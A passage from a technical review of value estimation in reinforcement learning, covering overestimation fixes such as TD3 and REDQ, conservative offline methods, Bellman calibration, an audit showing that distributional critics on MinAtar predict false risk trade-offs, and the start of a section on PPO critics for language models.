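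The remaining bias depends largely on how much of the network the two functions share. With two separate networks, overestimation fell so far that the values were often too low. The separate networks still scored 23% higher than Double DQN on an aggregate measure, but the version with shared layers scored 31% higher. On a subset of 11 games, Nagarajan and colleagues also trained each function on its own half of the experience. In the version with shared layers, this brought the average bias closer to zero but made play slightly worse. With separate networks, it lowered the values further and made play much worse. A method can therefore reduce the bias and still weaken the agent, in this case because splitting the data leaves each function with less to learn from.

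### Actor-critic agents and the lower of two critics

A robot's joints can apply any force within a range, so a control program can't list every action and pick the one with the highest estimated value. Actor-critic agents instead train a second network, the actor, alongside the value network, or critic. Training adjusts the actor to output actions with higher critic estimates. This favours actions whose value the critic overestimates, much as taking a maximum does.

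Fujimoto, van Hoof and Meger (2018), in *Addressing Function Approximation Error in Actor-Critic Methods*, measured overestimation on two simulated robots, the one-legged Hopper and the two-legged Walker2d. At intervals over a million steps of training, they averaged the critic's estimates over 10,000 states. They compared this with the average discounted return from 1,000 episodes of the current policy, started from states in the agent's stored experience. The estimates of DDPG, a standard actor-critic agent at the time, were clearly too high.

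Double DQN's remedy barely helped, because the actor changes slowly and the current and target critics are nearly the same. Training two actors, each with its own critic, worked better but left some overestimation. Fujimoto and colleagues settled on TD3, which trains two critics and uses the lower of their values in every target. This can make the values too low, but they considered that much less harmful than overestimation. The actor avoids underrated actions but moves toward overrated ones, whose values then spread to earlier states through the training targets.

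The average bias can be near zero even when individual errors are large, because overestimates and underestimates cancel out. In *Randomized Ensembled Double Q-Learning*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2021) therefore measured both the average and the spread of the bias. They ran the current policy from random starting states and, for each action taken, subtracted the discounted return that followed from the estimated value. They then divided these differences by the absolute value of the average return so that they could compare results from different stages of training.

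The spread matters because uneven errors can make the agent choose the wrong action, whereas a uniform error doesn't change how the actions rank and is easy to subtract. The measured spread somewhat overstates how much the errors vary, because each estimate is compared with the return from a single episode, which depends partly on luck.

Chen and colleagues' method, REDQ, keeps ten critics and uses the lower value from a randomly chosen pair in each target. It makes 20 training updates per step of experience, compared with one for standard agents. When the standard agent SAC was updated this often on Ant, a simulated four-legged robot, the bias in its values had a fluctuating average and a large spread. REDQ's values were slightly too low by a nearly constant amount, and the spread was small for most of training. The pattern was the same on three other simulated robots.

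Chen and colleagues also prove that the expected bias from one update depends on how many critics the minimum covers, not on how many the agent keeps. In the example with four equally good actions, the average excess is 1.03 s with one critic, 0.27 s with the lower of two, and −0.09 s with the lowest of three. The designer can therefore shift the estimates from too high to too low by including more critics in the minimum. In the experiments, including too many made the values so low that the agent had difficulty learning.

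### Learning from fixed data

When an agent overrates an action during ordinary training, it tends to try the action, get a worse result than it predicted, and lower its estimate. Offline reinforcement learning lacks this correction because the agent learns from a fixed set of recorded experience, perhaps from human operators or an older policy, and can't test its estimates.

Each recorded step contains a state, the action taken, the reward and the next state. The training target also needs the value of the action that the new policy would take in the next state. If the data contain no example of that action in that state, the critic has to extrapolate. Some extrapolated values will be much too high by chance, and the policy will prefer those actions. Bootstrapping then spreads the errors to other states, and the data contain nothing to correct them. Chen and colleagues note that the problem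 is much worse with continuous actions. Earlier researchers had found that DQN loses only a little performance when trained on recorded data from games with a few actions, while the estimates of actor-critic agents can grow without limit.

Conservative Q-Learning (CQL) deliberately underestimates values. In *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Kumar, Zhou and colleagues (2020) add a term to the training loss that lowers the Q-values of actions the policy favours and raises those of actions in the data. They prove that, if the policy changes slowly enough, its estimated value is a lower bound on its true value. On each of three Hopper datasets, CQL's predicted returns were lower than the actual returns, while those of the alternatives they tested, including taking the lowest value from several critics, were higher.

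The underestimation varies from state to state. According to *Reducing Conservativeness Oriented Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2021), its size without approximation error follows the Pearson χ² divergence between the learned policy π and the policy β that produced the data:

sum over actions of (π(a) − β(a))² / β(a)

The divergence is zero when the two policies are the same. If the learned policy always takes the same action in a state, the divergence is 1 when β took that action half the time and 9 when β took it 10% of the time. Two states with the same CQL estimate can therefore have quite different true values, and no recalibration based on the estimate alone can separate them.

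*Cal-QL* (2023), a later variant of CQL, uses "calibrated" in a narrower sense than the one used so far. The estimated value of the learned policy must be at least the true value of a reference policy, usually the one that produced the data. CQL's penalty is meant to keep the same estimate below the learned policy's true value. If the reference policy is worth 40 and the learned policy 70, any estimate between 40 and 70 is acceptable, whereas ordinary calibration requires estimates that average 70. The lower limit is useful when the agent later learns from new experience. If its estimates are below the returns of even poor behaviour, the first poor actions it tries will look like improvements, and it can unlearn what it knew. *Cal-QL* prevents this by no longer pushing an estimate down once it has fallen to the reference value.

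More recent work measures the drawbacks of pessimism. In *Posterior-Averaged Bellman Flow Matching for Distributional Critics*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained distributional critics, which output a distribution of returns. The critics' training targets average several sampled returns, and an optional setting makes the targets more pessimistic by giving high returns less weight. They tested fixed strengths of this setting and an adaptive version that applies more pessimism where two critics disagree. The table shows the results on a simulated robot-arm puzzle, averaged over eight training runs. Overestimation is given as a fraction of the range between the 5th and 95th percentiles of returns in the data.

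| Pessimism | Overestimation | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.380 | 49.0% |
| Fixed, 0.1 | 0.300 | 50.5% |
| Fixed, 0.3 | 0.220 | 45.5% |
| Fixed, 0.6 | 0.105 | 36.5% |
| Adaptive, up to 0.6 | 0.165 | 51.5% |

The adaptive version cut overestimation by more than half without an apparent loss of performance. Its success rate was 2.5 percentage points higher than with no pessimism, but success rates varied by about 10 points between runs, so the difference could easily be due to chance. The overestimation measure counts only errors above the true return, so a critic whose values were all far too low would get a perfect score.

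### Small Bellman errors and large value errors

Offline data contain no returns from the new policy, so a direct test of its values is usually impossible. A tempting substitute is the Bellman error, the mismatch between an estimate and its own target:

Bellman error = V(s) − average of (R + γV(next state))

The true values have zero Bellman error everywhere, and with full knowledge of every state and action, they are the only values that do. Even so, Fujimoto, Meger and colleagues (2022) found in *Why Should I Trust You, Bellman?* that the size of the Bellman error is only weakly related to that of the value error.

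One reason Bellman error can be a poor guide to value error is that errors on the two sides of the Bellman equation can cancel. Suppose every estimate is 1 too high and the discount is 0.99. The target is then 0.99 too high, which leaves a Bellman error of only 0.01. If the estimates are instead 1 too high and 1 too low in alternating states, the Bellman error is 1.99. The value errors are the same size in both cases, but the Bellman error is 199 times larger in the second. With the same discount, estimates that exceed their targets by 0.1 at every step are 10 too high, because the discounted excesses add up over future steps.

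When data are limited, infinitely many wrong value functions can have a Bellman error of exactly zero. Suppose the data contain a step from state A to state B with no reward, but nothing about what happens after B. With a discount factor of 0.99, estimates of 49.5 for A and 50 for B satisfy the Bellman equation, as do 495 and 500, even if the true value of both states is zero. In offline learning, the data also don't show what follows an untried action, so a critic can have zero Bellman error on every recorded step and still be very wrong about the return.

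### Bellman calibration

Van der Laan and Kallus propose a check that is weaker than a zero Bellman error in every state but easier to estimate. They call a value function v Bellman calibrated if

v(S) = E[R + γv(S′) | v(S)]

where S is a state, S′ is the next one, and actions follow the policy under test. States with an estimate of 20 should thus have an average target of 20, whereas ordinary calibration requires an average return of 20.

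A value function can be Bellman calibrated without distinguishing good states from bad ones. In a simple example, half of all states give a reward of 1 at every step, the other half give nothing, and an agent never moves between the two groups. With a discount of 0.9, the true values are 10 and 0. A value function that outputs 5 everywhere has an average target of 0.5 + 0.9 × 5 = 5, so it is Bellman calibrated. It is right on average, like the constant forecast of 0.575 in the first section.

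Van der Laan and Kallus account for both kinds of failure with a bound on the value error, the root-mean-square difference between the estimates and the true values:

value error ≤ √C/(1 − γ) × (calibration error + refinement error)

The calibration error is the typical gap between an estimate and the average target of states with that estimate. The refinement error is the error that would remain after the best possible correction based on the estimate alone, so it measures information missing from the prediction. For the constant estimate of 5, the calibration error is 0 and the refinement error is 5. The factor C is 1 if following the policy leaves the mix of states unchanged, and it grows if the policy leads toward states that are rare in the test population.

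Like the Bellman error, the Bellman calibration error can be much smaller than the error in the value estimates. If every estimate is 1 too high and the discount is 0.99, the calibration error is 0.01 and the refinement error is zero. With C = 1, the bound multiplies 0.01 by 100, which gives the true error of 1. A small calibration error is therefore reassuring only if it remains small when multiplied by 1/(1 − γ) and the data cover the states that the policy will reach.

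The repair algorithm fits a map from the original estimates to corrected ones:

1. Sort the states into bins by their original estimates.
2. Compute a target for each recorded step, using the current corrected value of the next state.
3. Replace the value of each bin with the average target of its states.
4. Repeat the second and third steps until the values settle.

Suppose the estimates in the example are 6 for good states and 2 for bad ones. The first pass changes them to 1 + 0.9 × 6 = 6.4 and 0.9 × 2 = 1.8, and further passes bring them to 10 and 0. The algorithm can correct these estimates completely because they already separated the two kinds of state. If every estimate had started at 5, the algorithm would change nothing.

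If another policy collected the data, the targets need to be adjusted. Van der Laan and Kallus reweight the recorded actions to match the new policy and combine this with a model that predicts the targets. The combined target is right on average if either the weights or the model is correct. They recommend choosing the bins by fitting a curve that never decreases, then keeping those bins fixed.

They tested the repair on simulated tasks whose true values they could compute, repeating each task 100 times. The table shows errors after correction as a fraction of the errors before it, with value error measured as mean squared error.

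| Problem with the original values | Correction | Value error | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong scale and offset | Straight line | 0.75 | 0.63 |
| Training stopped after four passes | Non-decreasing curve | 0.78 | 0.74 |
| Rewards changed after training | Straight line | 0.63 | 0.72 |
| Curved distortion of the scale | Non-decreasing curve | 0.92 | 0.54 |

In the third case, the original training used 2,000 samples with the old rewards, and the correction used only 100 with the new ones. The new rewards were a linear function of the old, so a linear correction would have fully fixed estimates that were perfect for the old rewards. In the last case, the calibration error fell by nearly half but the value error fell by only 8%, which suggests that most of the remaining error came from missing information.

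A harder test used recorded Hopper data and eleven policies. The recommended correction reduced the calibration error of a reasonably well-trained critic to 0.79 times its original size, or 0.77 by a second estimate. The critic's squared Bellman error hardly changed, at 1.002 times the original, and the error in predicting each policy's overall return was 0.98 times the original. Fitting a straight line or a simple non-decreasing curve instead could increase the calibration error. The test didn't compare estimates for individual states with returns, so it shows that the values became more consistent with their targets but not that they became more accurate.

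### When two critics disagree

Many of these agents already have two or more critics, so the disagreement between them is readily available as a warning. Li and colleagues tested this warning on the robot-arm puzzle at the end of training. They took 128 held-out state-action pairs and blended each recorded action with a random one in six proportions, from entirely recorded to entirely random. For each blended action, they averaged the returns of 64 rollouts that began with that action and then followed the trained policy, and compared this average with the mean prediction of the two critics.

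Prediction error and disagreement both tended to rise as the actions moved away from the data. Li and colleagues report a rank correlation of 0.943 between the two. They also tried a second warning sign, the predicted probability of a return above the 95th percentile of the data, whose correlation with the error was 0.886.

These correlations are less informative than they look, because each one compares only six pairs of averages, one for each level of blending. Li and colleagues averaged the error and the disagreement over all 128 pairs and eight training runs at each level before correlating them. With six levels, a correlation of 0.943 means the two rankings are identical except for one swap of neighbours. Two random rankings would agree at least this well only 6 times in 720, so the match is unlikely to be due to chance. But almost anything that increases as actions become more random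 would match the error about as well, including the proportion of randomness itself.

The result therefore supports only the claim that, on this task, the critics disagree more on average about the kinds of action for which they are less accurate. But an overseer usually needs to know whether a particular estimate is wrong. If half the estimates at one level of blending were accurate and half were badly wrong, the critics might still disagree equally about all of them. Average disagreement and average error could then correlate perfectly across the six levels, even though disagreement wouldn't help find the bad estimates at that level. Li and colleagues don't report correlations across the 128 pairs within each level, which would test this directly.

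Disagreement also doesn't reveal errors that the critics share. In this study, both critics train toward the same targets, which come from the average of their two target networks. If that average is too high in some state, both critics will learn the same excess. Zou, Shi and colleagues (2026) note this limitation in *CARE-VI*, where their method also uses disagreement to judge how far to trust a value. They add a fixed minimum to the estimated uncertainty, so that critics in near-perfect agreement never count as certain. This guards against small shared errors, but the minimum is the same in every state, so it can't show where the shared errors are.

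## C51, QR-DQN and IQN: predicted distributions of returns tested against the game

DQN and the actor-critic agents in the previous section predict average returns. Three successors of DQN (C51, QR-DQN and IQN) predict a probability distribution over returns for each action, and all three play Atari games much better than DQN. A cautious user could consult these distributions to avoid actions that could turn out very badly. But Prasad (2026), in *When Can Learned Uncertainty Be Trusted?*, replayed positions from three small video games thousands of times and found that many of the largest differences in risk the agents predicted between two actions did not exist.

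### Bins, fixed quantiles and a learned quantile function

*A Distributional Perspective on Reinforcement Learning* (Bellemare, Dabney and Munos, 2017) introduced C51, which fixes 51 evenly spaced possible returns in advance. For each action, its network outputs a probability for each of these returns. To build the training target, C51 takes the predicted distribution for the next state, multiplies each possible return by the discount and adds the reward. The results usually fall between the fixed returns, so C51 splits the probability of each between the two nearest. Suppose the fixed returns are whole numbers, the reward is 0.4 and the discount is 0.9. A return of 1 becomes 0.4 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.3, and C51 assigns 70% of its probability to 1 and 30% to 2. C51 then trains the network toward the resulting distribution with a cross-entropy loss.

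The split keeps the mean at 1.3 but adds a variance of 0.21 to a return that had none. This added variance builds up as training passes distributions back from state to state. If the discount is 0.99 and the shifted returns are spread evenly between the fixed ones, the predicted distribution's standard deviation settles at about 2.9 times the spacing, even in a long game with no randomness.

*Distributional Reinforcement Learning with Quantile Regression* (Dabney, Rowland and colleagues, 2017) presents QR-DQN, which fixes the probabilities and learns the returns. With four quantiles, the network estimates the returns at the 12.5%, 37.5%, 62.5% and 87.5% levels, and each estimate represents a quarter of the probability. In the basic form of the training rule, a target above the estimate for level τ raises the estimate by ατ, where α is the step size, and a target below lowers it by α(1 − τ).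 These changes balance when a fraction τ of the targets lies below the estimate. The Atari version uses 200 quantiles and smooths the loss for small errors. Unlike C51, QR-DQN doesn't need a range of returns set in advance.

*Implicit Quantile Networks for Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (Dabney, Ostrovski and colleagues, 2018) introduced IQN, which takes a quantile level τ as an input and outputs the return at that level, so it learns the whole quantile function. Training draws random levels between 0 and 1 and uses the same kind of loss as QR-DQN. To choose an action, IQN averages its outputs at 32 random levels. If it draws the levels only from below 10%, it gets the average of the worst 10% of returns, which risk managers call the expected shortfall.

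The table gives each agent's median score over 57 Atari games, as reported in the IQN paper, on a scale where a human tester scores 100%.

| Agent | Set in advance | Learned | Median score |
|---|---|---|---|
| DQN | Nothing | Mean return | 79% |
| C51 | Possible returns | Their probabilities | 178% |
| QR-DQN | Quantile levels | Returns at those levels | 193% |
| IQN | Nothing | Return at any level | 218% |

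### Better play from the mean alone

All three agents normally choose the action with the highest mean, as DQN does, so the shape of the distribution doesn't directly affect their moves. They may play better than DQN because training many outputs gives the network's shared layers more information about the game than training one. Dabney and colleagues tested this idea by training IQN with only one random quantile level per update. If the extra outputs were the whole explanation, this version should have played about as well as DQN, but it eventually scored about three times as high on six games. Using more levels per update did make early learning much faster. The idea could still be right, because the level changes with each update, so even the one-level version learns the whole distribution over time.

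Quantile learning may also estimate the mean itself more accurately than ordinary bootstrapping does. *Statistical Efficiency and Inference of Quantile Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (Cheng, Peng and Zhang, 2026) cites earlier work showing that it can. This may be because an extremely high target raises a quantile estimate no more than a slightly high one does, whereas ordinary bootstrapping moves an estimate in proportion to the error. DQN also limits its updates, but a single estimate trained that way drifts from the mean toward the median when returns are lopsided. The average of many quantiles stays closer to the mean.

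Neither explanation requires the distributions to be accurate. In an experiment reported in *Multivariate Distributional Reinforcement Learning Using Sliced Divergences* (2026), one training loss sometimes produced a collapsed distribution of returns whose mean was still comparable to the means from losses that fit the distribution well.

The predicted distributions affect play if the agent uses them to avoid risk. In the IQN experiments, two cautious versions of the agent scored much better than the standard one on Asterix and Assault, even though agents were judged by their average score. The more cautious version lost some performance on Q*bert and Space Invaders. Dabney and colleagues suggest that caution may keep the agent alive longer. If so, the gains don't show that the predicted worst cases were accurate.

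### Why quantile learning can miss the true distribution

Quantile learning reduces each target distribution to a limited number of quantiles before passing it back to earlier states. Dabney and colleagues prove that, for a fixed policy, repeating this step converges to a single stable result if each step is computed exactly. That result may differ from the true distribution, and may not even be the best approximation the quantiles allow.

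A small example with two quantiles, at the 25% and 75% levels, shows how the error arises. An agent makes two moves, each of which gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.2 and 0 otherwise, with no discounting. Before the second move, 80% of returns are 0, so both quantiles are 0. The target before the first move is then the first reward plus 0, so both quantiles are again 0. But the chance of a total reward of at least 1 is 1 − 0.8² = 0.36, so the correct 75% quantile before the first move is 1. The learned mean there is 0, while the true mean is 0.4.

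Using more quantiles reduces the error. Cheng and colleagues prove an upper bound on the error that depends on the number of quantiles and on how smoothly the returns are distributed. They treat the stable result as unique, while Prasad describes such results as non-unique. They may differ because a quantile can have more than one valid value. If half the returns are 0 and half are 10, for example, any number in between is a median, and the result is unique only if a rule picks one.

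Haußmann and Kandemir (2026) prove in *Stein Variational Distributional Reinforcement Learning* that a set of M equally weighted returns can't give an event a probability between zero and 1/M. With 128 returns, a disaster whose true probability is 0.5% gets either zero or at least 0.78%. Their method also learns a smooth density, and it estimated the probability of such a rare event far better than methods that use only 128 returns.

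C51 avoids the problem with quantiles, but its guarantees are also incomplete. *Distributional reinforcement learning with linear function approximation* (2019) notes that it isn't clear whether C51's loss converges when combined with the way it splits probability between neighbouring returns. *Quantile Q-Learning* (2025) describes a later relative of IQN that provably converges to the true distribution, but only as the number of quantiles and related statistics called expectiles grows to infinity.

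Quantile learning can estimate return distributions accurately in simple settings. Dabney and colleagues ran it with 32 quantiles for 10,000 episodes, under a fixed policy, in a two-room grid world with wind and random moves. The learned distribution at the start state came close to the returns from 1,000 rollouts. An Atari agent has no fixed policy and no separate estimates for each state, so experiments are needed to check whether its distributions are accurate.

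### Measuring a predicted trade-off

A risk-averse user needs to know how the risks of the available actions differ. Prasad therefore compared the two actions with the highest predicted means in each state, using a measure called the excess Wasserstein gap. It starts from the Wasserstein distance, the average difference between matching quantiles of the two distributions, and subtracts the difference between the means:

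excess gap = average of |θᵢ(a₁) − θᵢ(a₂)| − |mean(a₁) − mean(a₂)|

Here θᵢ(a) is the i-th quantile of the return from action a.

Suppose a safe action always pays 0.5 and a gamble pays 0.1 or 0.9 with equal probability. The gamble's payoffs are 0.4 below and 0.4 above the safe return, so the distance is 0.4. The means are equal, so the excess gap is also 0.4. If the gamble paid 0.6 or 1.0 instead, the distance would be (0.1 + 0.5)/2 = 0.3 and the means would also differ by 0.3, so the excess gap would be zero. Nobody would then have a reason to prefer the safe action, because the gamble would always pay more.

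Prasad proves that the excess gap is zero exactly when one action is at least as good as the other at every quantile. When the gap is positive, each action is better at some quantiles, so a user who worries about bad outcomes may want a different action from one who wants the highest average.

### The audit of 33 agents

Prasad trained agents on Breakout, Seaquest and Asterix from MinAtar, a set of miniature Atari games. Each game had five QR-DQN runs, three C51 runs and three IQN runs, for a total of 33. The games are random, partly because they sometimes repeat the agent's previous action instead of using the one it chose.

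For each run, Prasad collected 2,000 different states and ranked them by the excess gap in the agent's predictions. The audit covered 49 of them, seven from each of seven bands of the ranking, including 14 from the top 2%. For each of the two actions in each state, Prasad restarted the game 2,000 times from saved copies of the state, forced the action, and let the agent play on. The returns gave the true distributions, and therefore the true excess gap, up to sampling error.

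Two statistical tests then compared prediction and outcome:

- **Confirmation:** the audit confirmed a trade-off if the measured gap was larger than chance would produce. To find out what chance produces, Prasad split the rollouts of a single action into two halves and measured the gap between them.
- **Refutation:** the audit refuted a predicted gap if it was larger than the 97.5th percentile of the measured gap, which Prasad estimated by resampling the rollouts.

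Both tests corrected for the large number of states. Chance alone typically produced a gap of 0.07, so the audit could detect real trade-offs somewhat larger than that. It might neither confirm nor refute a small predicted trade-off.

| Agent | Result | Breakout | Seaquest | Asterix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| QR-DQN | Refuted, top 2% | 84% | 84% | 66% |
| QR-DQN | Refuted, rest | 20% | 15% | 5% |
| C51 | Refuted, top 2% | 81% | 95% | 57% |
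| C51 | Refuted, rest | 10% | 16% | 5% |
| IQN | Refuted, top 2% | 64% | 79% | 40% |
| IQN | Refuted, rest | 7% | 7% | 8% |

The audit refuted 40% to 95% of the strongest predicted trade-offs and, after the correction, confirmed none in the 1,617 states. The average correlation between predicted and measured gaps ranged from −0.11 to 0.08 across the agents and games.

The clearest errors were in Breakout, where the player bounces a ball off a paddle. In some states the player could no longer save the ball, and all 2,000 futures gave exactly the same return. QR-DQN still predicted wide distributions for the two actions, with excess gaps as large as 0.44. These lost-ball states made up 14 of the 70 Breakout states in the top 2% of the QR-DQN rankings.

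Hidden information could justify some predicted spread, because different game situations can look the same to the agent. Prasad therefore also looked at states where this had little effect. Among these states, the audit refuted 80% of QR-DQN's top predictions in Breakout and 91% in Asterix. Only one top state in Seaquest qualified.

The low correlation is weaker evidence than it looks, because if the real gaps are all close to zero, the predictions have hardly anything to correlate with. Another of Prasad's tests, which shuffled each QR-DQN agent's predictions among its audited states, has the same problem. The audit refuted an average of 81% of the top predictions after shuffling, against 79% in their real placement, but no placement can do well when there are no real trade-offs to find. The audit is therefore strong evidence of false alarms, but these two tests can't show whether the agents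 would miss a real trade-off in the same games.

### A game with known risks

If an audit confirms nothing, it may be because the audit cannot detect risk. To check this, Prasad built RiskyGrid, a ten-step corridor where the agent repeatedly chooses between a certain reward of 0.5 and a gamble that pays 0.5 plus or minus g on a fair coin flip. The size of g varies between steps, and the agent can see every value.

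Prasad trained three QR-DQN agents on this game and ran the same audit. It confirmed a trade-off in 143 of 147 states (97%), and the other four had no trade-off because g was zero. The predicted gaps were smaller than the true gaps but in nearly the right order, with a correlation of 0.92, and the agents identified the safer action in at least 99% of cases. In a version with weaker trade-offs, where g was between 0 and 0.4, the audit confirmed 96% to 100% of the real trade-offs and the correlation was 0.89.

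These results show that the audit can detect real risk and that QR-DQN can learn it. But the corridor is a much easier case than the arcade games. The agent sees the size of each gamble directly, and both actions have the same mean, so changes in the policy during training don't change the average return. Prasad had no test with known answers for games where faint risks depend on a long chain of events.

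### Where the false trade-offs come from

C51 doesn't learn quantiles, so the distortions of quantile learning can't fully explain its false trade-offs. Prasad attributes the errors mainly to the way all three agents learn, with a neural network that only approximates bootstrapped targets from a policy that keeps changing.

Longer training didn't lower the refutation rate. For QR-DQN on Breakout, the audit refuted 81% of the top predictions after 500,000 training steps and 83% after 3 million, although the score rose from 8.6 to 14.4. Across all 33 runs, score and refutation rate were almost uncorrelated. The errors also differed between agents trained in the same way. In a typical top state, the other QR-DQN agents for that game predicted a gap only 3.8% as large. Choosing the states with the largest predicted gaps therefore mostly selects the largest errors, as taking a maximum does in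 Q-learning.

Prasad also audited two pretrained QR-DQN agents for full-size Atari games. On Breakout, the audit refuted all 14 top predictions. The predicted gap averaged 0.184, while the measured gap averaged 0.000. On Seaquest, the audit refuted only two of 14, because the predicted gaps were too small to disprove. Both agents had trained without the random repetition of actions used in the audit, so these tests are not a full replication.

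### Acting on the predicted risk

A user may care more about which action is safer than about the size of the gap. From the top 2% of states, Prasad took those where the rollouts showed a clear difference between the actions in expected shortfall at 10%. He compared choosing the action with the better predicted shortfall against choosing the one with the higher predicted mean, regardless of risk. The table shows how often each method picked the safer action.

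| Agent and game | States | Predicted shortfall | Predicted mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| QR-DQN, Breakout | 27 | 81% | 44% |
| QR-DQN, Seaquest | 35 | 34% | 63% |
| QR-DQN, Asterix | 27 | 52% | 48% |
| C51, Breakout | 17 | 65% | 71% |
| C51, Seaquest | 18 | 28% | 56% |
| C51, Asterix | 14 | 36% | 57% |

This test is more informative than the correlations because the actions did differ. QR-DQN's predicted shortfall was useful in Breakout, where wrong choices based on it lost an average of 0.20 points of shortfall, compared with 1.36 for choices based on predicted mean. In Seaquest it did worse than chance, and the loss was more than twice that from ignoring risk. IQN's predictions were helpful in Breakout, no better than chance in Seaquest and misleading in Asterix. The samples are small, but the contrast between Breakout and Seaquest is too large to dismiss as chance. Prasad found nothing a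 user could check in advance to know whether the predictions would help.

Accurate risk estimates may explain less of the Breakout result than it seems. The audit found no confirmed trade-offs between safety and average return, so the safer action probably also had the higher average return in most of these states. If so, the predicted means ranked the two actions in the wrong order, and the lower quantiles happened to rank them better.

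### Repairs, including one that removes the warnings

Prasad tried three repairs. The first was to train QR-DQN to maximise its expected shortfall at 25% instead of its mean. The audit still refuted 88% to 98% of the top predictions and confirmed none.

The second averaged the quantiles of five networks. Compared with a single network, this lowered the refutation rate from 95% to 81% in Breakout, from 100% to 98% in Seaquest and from 95% to 57% in Asterix. Averaging also led to eight confirmed trade-offs in Breakout, but none in the other two games. It removes some of the noise that differs between networks, though the correlation with the true gaps remained low, at 0.14 or less.

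The third was recalibration. Prasad fitted a non-decreasing map from predicted to measured gaps on some of the states and applied it to the rest. On RiskyGrid, the audit refuted none of the corrected predictions, and they still flagged 98% to 99% of the real trade-offs. On MinAtar, the only map that lowered the refutation rate shrank the top predictions to between 12% and 22% of their original size, and the corrected predictions passed the audit only because they no longer flagged any trade-offs.

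A constant forecast has the same weakness. If MinAtar has no real trade-offs, shrinking the predictions is the right correction. But a user can't tell from a passed calibration check whether the corrected predictions would flag a real danger. Prasad also trained the same kind of network directly on the true distributions and found that it could fit them, so the network's design did not prevent accurate predictions.

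Prasad's audit didn't cover two methods that build better uncertainty estimates around an agent's raw output, a conformal method by Gan and colleagues and a calibrated evidential method by Stutts and colleagues. Prasad notes that these may behave differently. Conformal prediction typically uses held-out cases to find how wide an interval must be to contain, say, 90% of outcomes. Evidential methods train a network to estimate how much evidence supports its prediction, in order to separate chance in the game from a lack of data.

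A conformal guarantee normally applies to the average over many cases. If intervals contain the outcome in 98% of ordinary states but only 58% of dangerous ones, and a fifth of the states are dangerous, the overall coverage is 0.8 × 98% + 0.2 × 58% = 90%. The intervals would then meet a 90% target despite missing the outcome in 42% of dangerous states, where errors matter most. Correct coverage for each action also doesn't ensure that the predicted difference between two actions is right, so conformal methods would need the same kind of test.

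### Two mistakes in earlier versions of the audit

Prasad's first two versions of the audit gave convincing but wrong results. In the first, copying the game also copied its random number generator, so every restart replayed the same future. The "true" distribution therefore had no spread, and any predicted risk looked false. Prasad noticed only because a game in which enemies should appear at random had become predictable. The final audit gives each copy a new random seed.

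The second version used too few rollouts and a fixed threshold. Sampling error makes the measured excess gap positive even when the true gap is zero. In one highly variable Breakout state, the gap between two samples of 200 returns from the same distribution averaged about 0.07 and exceeded 0.22 in 5% of trials. With a threshold of 0.05, the second version confirmed two thirds of the predicted trade-offs, but all of those confirmations were noise. Sampling error shrinks with the square root of the number of rollouts, so using 2,000 rollouts lowers the average gap to about 0.02 and the level exceeded in 5% of trials to about 0.07. The final audit also compares each state with its own chance level instead of a fixed threshold.

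Even the corrected audit covers only part of what these agents predict. It tests differences in risk between two actions, so any error that affects both equally cancels out, including the extra spread that C51 adds to every distribution. It doesn't test whether the predicted means are accurate. Most of its evidence comes from three miniature games. The method also requires restarting from the same state thousands of times, which isn't possible with a physical robot.

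### Reading a value and planning with it

*Distributional Deep Hedging* (Cherrat, Kazdaghli and Kerenidis, 2026) tests a distributional critic under easier conditions. It simulates a trader who has sold an option and buys or sells the underlying share to limit the possible loss. The return is the trader's final profit or loss. Unlike the game-playing agents, the critic learned from complete returns under a fixed trading policy, so neither bootstrapping nor a changing policy could distort its predictions.

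Cherrat and colleagues first used a critic with 64 quantiles to estimate the value of the starting position under nine risk measures. All nine estimates were too optimistic, with errors of 0.6% to 3.8% for measures close to the plain average. The errors grew as the worst outcomes received more weight, reaching about 12% for the expected shortfall at 1% and 20% to 21% for the most cautious exponential measure, which gives large losses exponentially more weight.

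The limited number of quantiles probably explains part of this optimism. With 64 quantiles, only the lowest, at the 0.78% level, falls inside the worst 1%. For a normal distribution, that quantile lies 2.42 standard deviations below the mean, while the average of the worst 1% lies 2.67 below. Even a perfectly trained critic would therefore place that average about 9% too close to the mean.

The second experiment used critics to choose trades. The starting policy was a standard hedging formula, rounded to whole lots of shares, and a critic predicted the distribution of returns under that policy. At each date, a planner considered every allowed trade, used a market model to average over the next price movement, and applied the critic to the positions that could result. Cherrat and colleagues compared the planner's score with those of the starting policy and a near-optimal policy computed on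 a grid.

| Attitude to risk | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|
| Exponential, least cautious | 95% |
| Exponential, most cautious | 79% |
| Expected shortfall at 10% | 86% |
| Expected shortfall at 50% | 28%, then 3% after more passes |

Planning only needs to rank trades correctly, so under the exponential measure an error that is the same for every trade doesn't affect the plan. Expected shortfall also requires a threshold for what counts as a bad outcome, and the planner adjusted it after each pass. Cherrat and colleagues can prove that planning helps when the critic is accurate and the threshold keeps its original value. They can't prove it once the threshold changes, which may be why the method failed at 50%.

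The two experiments used different critics and slightly different trading problems, so they don't show that the same wrong values led to good decisions. The planner also had a model of the market, and MinAtar agents have no comparable model. In Seaquest, errors in the predicted distributions didn't cancel out between the two actions, and choosing actions by predicted shortfall was worse than ignoring risk.

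## Language models trained by reinforcement learning: critics tested against repeated continuations

Prasad tested the predictions of game-playing agents by restarting a game thousands of times from a saved position. Researchers can run the same kind of test with language models by giving a model its own unfinished answer and having it write many different endings. Such tests show that critics for mathematical reasoning predict fairly well which problems a model will solve, but barely detect the step where an answer goes wrong.

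### The value of an unfinished answer

A language model writes its answer one token at a time. In reinforcement learning, each token is an action, and the state is the question plus the tokens written so far. The reward usually comes only at the end, 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. With no discounting, the value of an unfinished answer is therefore the chance it will end up correct, as in the first section.

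Proximal policy optimization (PPO), a widely used training method, trains a critic alongside the language model. The critic typically starts as a copy of a language model, with a scalar head in place of the layer that outputs tokens. PPO uses the critic to estimate each token's advantage, or how much better it is than the model's average choice at that point. It then raises the probability of tokens with a positive advantage and lowers the probability of those with a negative one, limiting how much a single update can change them.

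If the values were exact, a token's advantage would simply be the change in value it causes. A token that raises the chance of success from 0.6 to 0.8 has an advantage of 0.2. In practice PPO adds up the critic's value changes from that token to the end of the answer, and each change counts λ times as much as the one before it. The last change in the sum runs from the critic's final estimate to the actual reward. With λ = 1, everything in between cancels:

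advantage = final reward − V(before the token)

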